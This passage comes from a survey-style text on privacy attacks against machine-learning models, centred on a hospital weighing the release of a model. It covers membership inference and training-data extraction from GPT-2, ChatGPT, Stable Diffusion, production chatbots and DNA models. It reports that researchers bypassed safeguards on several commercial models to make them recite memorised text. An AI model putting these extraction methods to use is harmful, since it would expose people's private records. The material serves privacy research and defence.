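Hayes and colleagues' models are tiny by current standards and were trained from scratch on a vast amount of text. A hospital is more likely to fine-tune an existing model on a modest number of its own letters, making several passes over them, which is riskier. Tao and Shokri fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on news articles and attacked it with InfoRMIA, using one reference model. After one pass, the attack had an AUC of 0.843 and found 23% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. After four passes,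 the AUC was 0.945, but the share found at that false-positive rate fell to 16%.

A membership score for a whole letter is still a crude measure of what has leaked from it. In another test, Tao and Shokri fine-tuned GPT-2 on text containing made-up personal details and scored each token separately. The tokens that carried the personal details scored slightly lower on average than the rest, and two of the ten most strongly memorised passages contained no personal details. So a high score for a discharge letter may mean only that the model has learned the hospital's standard closing paragraph.

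### The case against worrying

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (March 2026) argue that the field overstates the danger. They first consider what an attacker learns from a correct inference. Suppose an attacker knows a man's age, sex and postcode, finds that a matching record was in the training data, and hopes to learn his diagnosis. If the data cover only a sample of the population, the record might belong to another man with the same details, so he can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data cover everybody, nobody else fits, but then his presence in the dataset was already known. Even when the record is certainly his, the attacker learns the diagnosis only if no other matching record has a different one.

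Their other complaints concern the experiments. They examined 61 combinations of attack and dataset from 13 well-known papers. They could measure overfitting for 37 of these, and in 27 the target model was more than 10 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data. Few of the models came close to the accuracy of the best available. Only 16 of the 61 combinations kept a precision of 95% if one candidate in ten was a member. By their calculation, the attack on the Texas hospital model wrongly flagged about 39% of non-members, so a flag would only about double the odds that a record was a member. They also rated 8 of the 13 attacks, including LiRA and RMIA, as resource-intensive. No attack met all of their conditions at once. They conclude that defences such as differential privacy, which limits how well any such attack can do, reduce accuracy more than the threat justifies.

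In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) retrained a model that sorts photographs into ten categories, using the usual precautions against overfitting, such as randomly altering the images during training. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the share of members that LiRA found dropped from 10.3% to 2.7%. It dropped to 0.5% when they fine-tuned a model already trained on other images. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with the precautions, and to 97.0% with fine-tuning.

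They also made the attacker choose the threshold using only the reference models, since a real attacker can't calibrate it on the target's own training data. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% against the model with the precautions, but the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely from one target model to the next. A flag was right 91% of the time when one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% of the time when one in a hundred was. Repeating the whole experiment also produced quite different lists of flagged images.

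### What the critics leave standing

The deniability argument depends on the attacker knowing only a few common facts. It is much weaker if the attacker holds a detailed record, such as a genome or a full list of admissions with dates, because no second person is likely to match it. It also depends on the secret being a field in the record, but at the HIV clinic the secret is that the person is in the data. Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership in such a training set can by itself violate someone's privacy. Complete coverage doesn't help here either, because a register of every HIV patient in a country still leaves out most of the population.

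A precision of 95% is also a demanding standard for judging whether an attack is harmful. It might suit a court, but an insurer that quietly turns people away or a suspicious relative will act on much less. Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that a moderately reliable flag can provide targets for further investigation.

Carlini and colleagues had already made the most important point, that a low average success rate does not protect the few people who are exposed. If an attack identifies 0.5% of members with very few false positives, it still exposes 200 of the hospital's 40,000 patients. The unstable lists do little to help those 200, because the attacker is working with the one released model. If that model leaks a patient's membership, it doesn't help the patient that another training run would have leaked someone else's. The instability also means the hospital can't reliably find the exposed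 patients in advance and leave them out.

The computation an attack needs is a barrier for some models but not others. Jebreel and colleagues call an attack disproportionate if it takes as much computation as training the target. By that standard, most attacks on a model of Foresight's size would be disproportionate. But a readmission model might train in minutes on an ordinary computer, and training 256 imitations of it would take little computation. RMIA and InfoRMIA have reduced the number of imitations needed to a handful.

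The critics are still probably right about many ordinary clinical models. Shokri and colleagues also attacked a model that used 14 census facts to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was 84.8% accurate on its training data and 84.2% accurate on new data, and the attack's precision was 50.3%, barely better than guessing. A readmission model that gives a single probability, uses a few dozen facts and trains on 40,000 patients is much closer to the census model than to the Texas model, which had 6,170 facts and 100 possible answers. The hospital can check by running the strong attacks before it releases the model.

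### Disease registries and national datasets

Suppose a country of 10 million people has a registry of the 10,000 who have a certain rare disease, and a researcher publishes a model trained on all of them. If the 5% attack described above works on this model, someone who could test the entire population would flag about 500 patients and nearly 10,000 healthy people. This is a poor way to compile a list of patients. The danger is to people already suspected of having the disease. An employer who thinks a worker has a one in ten chance of having it, perhaps because of unexplained absences, would be 85% sure if the attack flagged that worker.

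The attacker would need the worker's record in the form the model takes as input. If the model takes a list of diagnoses and medicines, anyone who can supply that list probably already knows about the disease. But a model that predicts how fast the disease will progress from a genome or a routine blood test needs no input that names the disease, and a testing company, a relative or a thief might have that data. Membership inference is therefore a good reason for a registry to restrict who gets the model, or at least to test it thoroughly first. It is a much weaker reason to refuse researchers who can already read the registry.

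An attacker learns less from membership inference when the dataset is national. Foresight's training records covered close to the entire population of England, so an attacker could already assume that almost anyone living there was in the data. An attack might reveal that somebody was missing, perhaps because they had opted out, but that is much less sensitive than a diagnosis. The more serious concern with a model like Foresight is that it might reveal what the records contain.

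The membership risk changes when a project uses only part of a national dataset. A model trained only on the people in it who have been diagnosed with psychosis has the same risk as one trained on a psychosis registry, however many millions of other people the full dataset contains.

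## Extracting training examples from large neural networks

An attacker who uses membership inference must already have the record, whereas training-data extraction can recover text or images from the training data with only access to the model. Extraction is therefore the greater worry with a national model like Foresight.

Most extraction attacks have the same three steps:

1. Generate a great deal of output from the model.
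2. Rank the outputs by signs of memorisation, such as an unusually low loss.
3. Check the top candidates against the training data, or against the best available substitute.

The second step is membership inference again, applied to the model's own output. Researchers need the third step to count their successes. A real attacker usually has to rely on the ranking instead, because nobody outside the hospital has the files to compare with.

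### GPT-2, 2020

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. It removed duplicate pages and trained on the rest about 12 times. The model's loss was only about 10% lower on this text than on new text, and the common view was that a model with such a small gap had memorised very little. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tested that view on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. They could only query the model, but they could see the probability of every token.

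They generated three batches of 200,000 passages, each 256 tokens long. For the first batch, they gave the model no prompt. For the second, they made its choices much more random over the first 20 tokens to vary the openings. For the third, they started each passage with five to ten tokens from a web page.

The obvious way to rank the passages is by perplexity, a version of the loss:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ))

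Here n is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a 50% chance and 100 if every token had a 1% chance.

Ranking passages by perplexity alone worked poorly. Only 9 of 100 highly ranked passages from the first batch came from the training data, and only 3 of 100 from the second. GPT-2 gives a high probability to any sentence it has already repeated a few times, so repetitive passages ranked highly.

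Carlini and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity on a passage with a second measure of how predictable the passage was. The second measures they used included the perplexity of a smaller GPT-2, which has less room to memorise, and the passage's size after compression with zlib, a file-compression program. Because zlib compresses repeated text well, a passage that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib can't shrink much may have been memorised. LiRA uses reference models for the same reason.

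The researchers applied six rankings to each batch and took 100 passages from each of the 18 lists. They searched for these 1,800 passages on the web, and OpenAI checked them against the training data, which showed that 604 were genuine. The best list, which combined web-text prompts with the zlib ranking, contained 67 genuine passages, but most of what zlib found was widely copied text such as headlines and licences. It found only one random-looking string, such as an identifier or a key, while the rankings that used the two smaller GPT-2 models found 13 and 10. An attack with a higher success rate may therefore recover less private material.

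Among the 604 passages, 46 named people outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another contained the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in only one training document. Some passages came from pages that their owners had since taken off the web. Similarly, if a patient withdrew consent after a hospital had trained a model on their file, deleting the file would not change the model's weights.

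GPT-2 also joined unrelated memorised fragments. One output was a news report of a real 2013 murder, but it named the killer as someone who died in the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. An attacker who couldn't check the output couldn't spot the mistake. A model that writes discharge letters might similarly attach one patient's diagnosis to another patient's name.

The 604 passages are a small part of what GPT-2 had memorised, since the researchers examined only 1,800 of the 600,000 samples they generated. They recovered a file of 1,450 lines by continuing to generate from the end of one passage of code. The researchers chose GPT-2 as the target because its training text was already public.

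### Images, 2023

The same three steps work on pictures. Stable Diffusion, an image generator with openly available weights, is a diffusion model. Its developers trained it to predict the random noise they had added to real pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, guided by a caption.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, had no loss to rank by when they attacked Stable Diffusion through queries. They relied on the randomness instead. Different starting noise should produce different pictures, so they generated 500 pictures for each caption and predicted that the model had memorised an image if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. To check a candidate, they measured its distance from a training image:

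distance = √(Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

Each image has d values, aᵢ for one and bᵢ for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it a distance of about 0.02 from the original. Nasr and colleagues counted a picture as extracted if its distance from a training image was at most 0.15.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" generated 175 million pictures with Stable Diffusion, using the captions of the 350,000 images with the most copies in the training data. This produced 94 extracted images, or 109 with the near-copies identified by eye. More than half were photographs of a recognisable person. Imagen, a larger Google model that the public could not download, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most copied images.

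These images were easy targets, so the researchers also tried the training images that least resembled any others. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual, and each of those 3 appeared only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 most unusual. The researchers attributed the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset. A hospital that trained an image generator on its own scans would have a far smaller dataset than either model had.

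They then trained 16 small diffusion models, each on half of a collection of 50,000 tiny photographs, and generated about a million pictures. Among these they found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the collection. This measured memorisation and was not an attack, because they skipped the ranking and compared the pictures directly with the training data. The copies still account for most of the "over a thousand" extracted examples in the paper's abstract.

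Some researchers had proposed protecting patients by publishing artificial scans from diffusion models in place of real ones. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the models may be unfit for this. An artificial scan that copies a real one does not protect the patient, so a hospital would have to compare every artificial scan with its training data before publishing.

### Completing a known opening

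What a language model reproduces depends heavily on the prompt. Given "3.14159", GPT-2 correctly produced the first 25 digits of pi, and given "pi is 3.14159", it produced 799. Carlini and colleagues had extracted 273 passages using web-text prompts. GPT-2 reliably reproduced none of them from the same short prompt, but it reliably reproduced nearly all of them when given all the text that came before the passage.

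A simple test for memorization is to give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and see whether it produces the other 50. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls text that passes such a test "discoverable", and calls it "extractable" if an attacker can recover it without having the training data. Earlier studies had found that many large language models could complete roughly 1% of their training data.

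Nasr and colleagues compared two ways of extracting training data from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. Given the true openings of a set of sample passages, the model completed 5,010 of them. Prompting it with random scraps of Wikipedia recovered just over a third of those 5,010, after several hundred billion tokens of output, along with 618 passages that the first method had missed.

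On web text, the completion test overstates what an attacker can do, because few attackers have the first half of a document without the second. But a discharge letter typically opens with the patient's name, date of birth, address and date of admission, all of which a relative or an employer may know. For a hospital, the test is therefore close to an attack that someone might try.

### Open models and ChatGPT, 2023

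Checking by hand had limited the GPT-2 study, so Nasr and colleagues built an index that let them search an entire training set quickly. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine models whose training data was public, and counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row (about 37 words) matched the training data exactly. To choose that length, they looked for accidental overlaps between the training data and news articles written after it. Apart from quotations, none was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that length to be safe.

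Memorised text made up between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised 50-token passages. GPT-Neo 6B produced about 590,000, and more than 30 million when the researchers generated 500 times as much text from it. Larger models and models trained for longer generally leaked more.

When researchers gave ChatGPT ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of its output matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text that they used in place of OpenAI's secret training data. This was a lower share than for any other model they tested. After they bypassed its safeguards, $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also searched 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and 16.9% of them contained details that the model had memorised.

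These figures are probably too low. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs and found 150 of them, but their nine-terabyte collection contained only 70. They also estimated that an attacker who spent more could recover at least ten times as much data.

The completion test would have missed nearly all of this. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the openings of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from it, it completed 3.5% of them exactly. A closely related OpenAI model that had not been trained to act as a chatbot completed 75%. A hospital that tested only the finished chatbot could therefore conclude that it had memorised almost nothing, when chatbot training had only made the memorised text harder to extract.

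Anyone with the weights can remove this kind of training, and sometimes it can be removed without them. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted pieces of New York Times articles from its earlier training data. Permission to fine-tune a model therefore gives more access than querying it but less than having its weights. A hospital that lets outsiders fine-tune its chatbot on their own letters would be giving them more access than it might realise.

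These results are now out of date. The models in the 2023 study are several generations old. OpenAI had 90 days' warning before the study came out, and the method did not work on any other commercial model the researchers tried.

### Famous books, 2025

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 by supplying the opening of a book and measuring how much of the rest each model produced. They had to bypass safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 started to recite when asked directly, although the researchers later worked around a copyright filter on Gemini.

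To score an output, they looked for sequences of words that matched the book in the same order, joined sequences separated by only a few words, and discarded any joined block with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the number of remaining matching words divided by the number of words in the book. It can be too low because it leaves out text the model produced in the wrong order. The table shows each model's best run on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

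| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block, in words | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 reproduced most of the first chapter and then refused to continue. Prompting it with the openings of other chapters produced other memorised text, so the 4% partly reflects its safeguards.

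The Harry Potter book was also unusually easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books, most of them chosen because an earlier study had found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had memorised them heavily. Even so, most runs recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude produced nearly all of four books, two of them out of copyright. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none of the models could continue it.

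In December 2025, after a 90-day notice period, the method still worked on some of the systems. The result shows that a paying customer could extract thousands of consecutive words from some commercial systems in 2025 despite their safeguards. The companies have since released newer models, and the result may not hold for those.

Another 2026 study reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, but Cooper objects that it counted matches of only five words, which can arise by chance or from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that even a long exact match is little evidence of memorization if the model could have copied it from the prompt.

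### How many attempts a leak takes

Researchers usually run the completion test with the model always choosing the most probable next token. A chatbot normally picks at random among several probable tokens, so it may produce a memorised passage on some attempts and not on others. The test gives only a yes or a no, so it doesn't measure how often the passage would appear.

The alternative is to compute the probability of a leak. For a given opening, the chance that the model continues with exactly the right 50 tokens is the product of the chances of the individual tokens:

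p = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x₅₀)

If every token has a 96% chance, p is about 0.13. If every token has an 87% chance, p is about 0.001. Anyone with the weights and the passage can work this out in a single pass, without generating any text. The number of attempts that an attacker needs for a chance c of at least one success is

attempts = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, an even chance of at least one success takes 693 attempts, and a 99% chance takes about 4,600. The 230,000 attempts in Hayes and colleagues' membership experiments correspond to a p of about one in 100,000.

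Requiring an exact copy still misses some leaks. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta. The most probable continuation differs slightly from the book, so the ordinary test counts this as a failed extraction. Yet the exact text has a probability of 14.3%, or about one attempt in seven. Two near-copies have probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so about 36% of attempts would produce one of the three.

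Adding up the probabilities of all the near-copies of a passage is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two places. Estimating the total by generating text at random can take around 100,000 attempts for each passage. Cooper and colleagues instead keep the 20 or so most probable partial continuations at each token, extending each with its most probable next tokens and again keeping the best 20. At the end, they add up the probabilities of the continuations within a few edits of the true passage. The sum can leave out some near-copies but includes no false ones, so the real risk is at least that high. This takes about as much computation as 20 random attempts.

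For 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested, OLMo 2 32B, another open model, had at least a 0.001 chance of producing an exact copy. Counting near-copies as well raised that share to 2.57%, and for some passages it raised the probability from zero to more than 0.85. These cases are the most worrying for a hospital, because a letter reproduced with one word changed can still reveal the diagnosis.

The calculation also helps a hospital decide whether to offer query access or release the weights. Suppose the hospital limits each outside user to 1,000 queries. If a user devoted all of them to one letter, a letter with a p of 0.001 would have a 63% chance of coming out at least once, while a letter with a p of one in 100,000 would have a 1% chance. The user would also have to recognise the right version among hundreds of wrong ones. Someone who has the weights can make unlimited attempts and see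 the probability of each version. The hospital can calculate p for every letter in its training data, but it has to choose which opening to assume the attacker knows, and a longer opening usually raises the risk.

### Diffusion language models

Most language models produce text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, beginning with those it is most confident about. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such models leak as much training data as ordinary ones.

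Researchers trained a diffusion language model and an ordinary language model, each with 1.1 billion weights, on the same text. They then fine-tuned both for one pass on emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal messages became public after its collapse. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address in 3,000 texts, and counted the addresses it would have at least a 50% chance of producing within 10,000 attempts. The count was 213 for the ordinary model and 16 for the diffusion model, even when the diffusion model filled in one token per round. When it filled in all the blanks at once, the count was zero.

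More rounds increase leakage because every correct token helps the model predict the next. Luo and colleagues prove this for filling in tokens in a fixed order, assuming that more correct context never lowers the chance of getting the rest right. An ordinary model is the extreme case because it always produces one token at a time. A hospital that ran a diffusion model for outside users could limit the number of rounds, which would also make answers faster. If it released the weights, the recipients could set the number themselves.

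The advantage did not hold for a larger model trained on more text. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, had trained on about 150 times as much text as the two small models. After the same fine-tuning, it reproduced 179 addresses when generating one token per round and 9 when generating all tokens in a single round. It also reproduced 23 phone numbers, compared with 5 for the small ordinary model and none for the small diffusion model.

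Some of the recovered addresses may be good guesses, because company addresses tend to follow a pattern and the preceding text may name the person. Luo and colleagues removed prompts that contained another email address, which makes guessing harder but still possible. They also checked that their diffusion models gave higher probabilities to Enron text than to emails from a spam-filter test collection that was not in the training data. But the two collections differ in many other ways, so this comparison has the same weakness as the membership tests that compared old text with new.

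### From famous books to patients' letters

The extraction of 95.8% of a Harry Potter book is a poor forecast for a hospital's model, mainly because a famous novel appears in training data many times, in pirated copies, quotations and study guides, while a patient's letter appears once or perhaps a few times. One of the 13 books that Ahmed and colleagues tried was *The Duchess War*, a much less famous historical romance, and all four models failed to continue even its opening.

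Repetition within a single document also affects whether text can be extracted. Carlini and colleagues found a page in GPT-2's training data that listed web addresses, some of them many times. In 10,000 attempts, the largest GPT-2 produced every address in their sample that occurred 33 times or more, and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest GPT-2 produced none of the addresses. Hospital files contain similar repetition. If a patient has been admitted 40 times, the same name, address and list of diagnoses may appear at the top of 40 letters. Patients with the most admissions, who are often the sickest, may therefore be the most exposed.

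Training examples that appear only once can still be extracted, as researchers showed with three images from Imagen. A model can also memorize a small collection of letters without duplicates if it trains on them several times.

The latest results extend extraction to DNA. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (October 2026) reports an attack on Evo 2 7B, which predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence as GPT-2 predicts the next word. One set of 85 matches came from 70 training records. All 70 were plasmids (small rings of DNA found mostly in bacteria) or viruses that infect bacteria. This shows that a DNA model can reproduce long stretches of its training data, but it is weak evidence of how easily one could reproduce a patient's genome.

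Removing repeated text before training is a precaution against memorisation, but its effect depends on how it is done. Nasr and colleagues compared two 6.9-billion-weight versions of Pythia, a family of open models, one trained on the full dataset and the other on a copy without duplicate documents. In a billion tokens of output from each, they found about 1.28 million different memorised passages from the first and 1.31 million from the second. They concluded that the cleaning was too coarse, because different documents can share long passages. A hospital that deleted only identical letters would keep those that differ by a date and a line about the latest admission.

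## Which records are memorised, and how to tell memory from a good guess

Removing identical documents from Pythia's training data made almost no difference to what the model memorised, but removing near-duplicates and repeated passages as well can reduce memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained on uncleaned text produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on text cleaned this way. Repetition is only one cause of memorisation, so a hospital that wants to know which patients its model exposes has to consider several others.

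### What raises the chance

The risk to a record grows faster than the number of copies. According to the survey, models seldom memorise text that appears only a few times, but they reproduce heavily repeated text far out of proportion to its share of the data. A patient whose address appears on 40 letters may therefore face much more than 40 times the risk of a patient with one letter.

Larger models memorise more. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that each doubling in size adds a roughly similar amount of memorisation, but that model families differ a good deal. OLMo 3, for example, memorises less than OLMo 2 at the same size, so size alone is a poor guide to risk.

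A longer opening helps an attacker, as experiments on GPT-2 showed. The survey reports that the chance of an exact reproduction rises by orders of magnitude as the opening lengthens from 50 to 950 tokens.

The type of model can matter more than any of these. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on emergency-department records, each on a random half of the patients. For each patient, they tested whether the 100 or so models trained on that patient's data made different predictions from the 100 or so that were not. With a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, the predictions differed detectably for 93.5% of the training records. The figure was 3.6% for a neural network and 0.8% for logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. The researchers had tuned all three types of model for accuracy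 on new patients.

An attacker has one model rather than 200, so a detectable difference is not yet a practical leak. But random forests are a common choice for readmission models like the one in the hospital example. Knolle and colleagues also found that the random forest's predictions shifted for 2.25% of the same patients' later records, by as much as 16.7 percentage points, although those records were not in its training data. An attacker might therefore get some signal from a newer record than the one used in training.

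### Why rare cases are hard to leave out

Unusual records are also more likely to be memorised, and *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that this is unavoidable. The paper models a dataset as a mixture of many groups, a few common and most rare. In any sample, some groups will have exactly one member.

Suppose one of the hospital's 40,000 patients has a rare enzyme disorder and came back within a week, for a reason that couldn't have been predicted from any other file. If the disorder affects one patient in 40,000, the hospital can expect about one more among its next 40,000 patients, and a model that has memorised the first case will probably get the second one right. If the disorder affects one patient in ten million, memorising the case gains almost nothing. Either way, the disorder appears once in the training data, so a model that ignores lone cases to avoid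 memorising useless ones will also miss the useful ones.

Feldman defines how far a model has memorised the answer for record i as

memorisation = Pr[right answer for i, training with i] − Pr[right answer for i, training without i]

If models trained on the enzyme patient's file predict the readmission 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 10% of the time, the memorisation value is 0.85. Feldman suggests calling an answer memorised when this value passes a fixed level, such as 0.5.

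How much accuracy a model loses by not memorising depends on how many records are alone in their group. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 records drawn from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the records are then alone in their group. With ten equally common answers, the best possible model has an error rate of about 15%, and a model that fits none of these lone records has one about 7 percentage points higher.

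The records of patients with rare diseases are the ones a model most needs to memorise, and also the easiest to recognise. Deleting them before training would protect those patients but disadvantage future patients with the same disease. However, rarity here means rarity in the training data, so a registry that pools patients from 30 hospitals would have fewer lone cases than each hospital would have alone. On Feldman's argument, a data holder that refuses to pool its records may end up with a model that memorises more.

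The argument concerns only the answer attached to a record, not the whole record. It explains why a readmission model would store the fact that such a patient came back, but not why a letter-writing model would store the patient's address. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also cautions that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of features.

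### A diagnosis the model could have guessed

A model that names the right diagnosis may have memorised the patient's record or inferred the diagnosis from general medical knowledge. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, with a model that continues a patient's record from its first few entries. Given one patient's very low count of a type of immune cell, the model predicted HIV in more than 30% of its attempts, but a doctor might suspect HIV too. For a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a short emergency visit, it predicted alcohol abuse 31% of the time, though the evidence for that diagnosis was much weaker.

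Tonekaboni and colleagues test for memorisation by changing an identifying detail in the prompt, such as the patient's age, and keeping the rest the same. If the diagnosis disappears after a small change, the model was probably recalling one person. In the two cases they show, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed the same for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern.

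The researchers also prompted the model with an age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data, because such a patient is easier to identify. Two prompts gave worrying results, but the diagnoses in them were dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode. These practically amount to the sensitive fact the researchers were testing for, so the results are poor evidence of memorisation.

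Changing the age detects only memories that depend on age. A more general approach is to measure how well the model does on similar records it can't have seen.

### Scoring text the model has never seen

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* turns this idea into a test with a known error rate:

1. Fix the model, the prompt (here, the 50 tokens before each passage) and the score, which is the probability that the model continues with exactly the right text.
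2. Collect control passages of the same kind and length that the model can't have seen, for example because people wrote them after its training ended.
3. Score the controls, and set the threshold at one of the highest scores. With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this is the fifth highest.
4. Score the suspected passage, and call it memorised only if it beats the threshold.

The test has a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. If the model had never seen the suspected passage, the passage's score would come from the same pool as the controls' scores and would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking. It would beat the fifth-highest control only if it landed in the top five, which has a probability of 5/5,001. The model may still have memorised a passage that scores below the threshold, so the test can't rule out memorisation.

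The researchers applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after training had ended. The first two rows of the table show how often the model completed a passage exactly when it always chose the most probable next token. The last two rows are based on the probabilities the model assigned to tokens.

| | 10-token passages | 50-token passages |
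|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor from unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to count as memorised, at 0.1% false positives | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that level, less false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The model can correctly complete some text it has never seen, and this guessing accounts for about a quarter of the apparent 10-token leaks (1.84 out of 7.54). For 50 tokens, the estimated guessing rate rests on a single match, and the supposedly unseen text turned out to include some from before the training cut-off, so the true rate is lower still. Longer passages give fewer matches but better evidence of memorisation, because a model can often guess the end of a phrase but almost never the rest of a paragraph.

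Larger models are also better guessers, so the same method of comparing passages with controls scored by the same model helps show whether they memorise more. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the memorised share of the 50-token passages was 2.74% for the version with 7 billion weights, 3.68% for 13 billion and 3.70% for 32 billion. Memorisation therefore does increase with size, although at this strict false-positive rate the test can't separate the two larger models.

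Finding genuine controls is the hard part. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained older text, and removing them raised the memorised share at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. Older text among the controls makes the test more likely to miss memorised passages, while controls that are harder to predict than the suspected passages make it more likely to flag passages that weren't memorised. A hospital should choose patients at random and hold back all their letters, because a held-out letter may share most of its text with another letter about the same patient. It would also need enough controls, since with 500 the lowest error rate that the test can guarantee is 1 in 501.

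The test needs only one model, so it takes less computation than LiRA, which needs many. However, it uses a threshold set by routine letters, even for a patient with a rare disease. The model might have given that patient's letter a probability of 10⁻³⁰ without training on it and 10⁻¹² after. Despite this huge increase, the letter would still fall below a threshold of 10⁻⁸. A hospital worried about its rarest patients would need reference models as well.

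### Can a model complete what it never saw?

Two papers from 2025 give reasons to doubt that reproducing text is good evidence of memorisation. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed passages from the training data and found that models could still complete some of them, including a calendar of dates in December, the alphabet, and a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with a smaller model and sets out the design. The researchers find passages that a model completes word for word, delete every exact copy of 1,000 of them from the training data, train again, and check whether the new model still completes them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, also argue that extraction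 is unreliable evidence of memorisation.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replies that neither group removed near-duplicates of the training data from the text they treated as unseen. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that near-duplicates account for most of what models memorise from large collections of text. If a model can still recite the list of presidents after one page containing it is removed from the training data, the model has probably seen the list on many other pages.

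This reply is convincing for the presidents but less so for the calendar, since a model can continue a calendar just by counting. The matched comparison helps here, because a calendar for a later year would score just as high and raise the threshold. To show this with an extreme case, the researchers asked a chatbot version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages word for word. It did so for 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages it had never seen, so the test gives no evidence of memorisation.

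The critics are right that a match on its own proves little, especially a short one. Cooper makes the same complaint about the study that counted five-word matches. Its researchers prompted the models with detailed summaries of each excerpt and collected 100 outputs per excerpt, which for a typical book produces about 100 times as much text as the book itself. In that much text, a phrase like "two cups on the table" will turn up whether or not the model memorised it. Hospital letters are full of such common phrases, so a model that ends a letter with the usual advice about seeing a GP has not revealed anything about the patient.

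### Memorised but out of reach

For books, the researchers paired a novel that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on with a later book by the same author. They scored every overlapping 50-token passage in both, removed quotations of older works from the later book, and used its highest remaining score as the threshold. Each pair has only one control book, so this version of the test has no guaranteed error rate.

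The threshold for Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* was a probability of 10⁻²¹, and passages above it covered 68.5% of the book. The figure was 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and close to zero for Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*. But only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* had at least a 95% chance of coming out word for word within 100,000 tries, or 18.7% allowing a few changed tokens.

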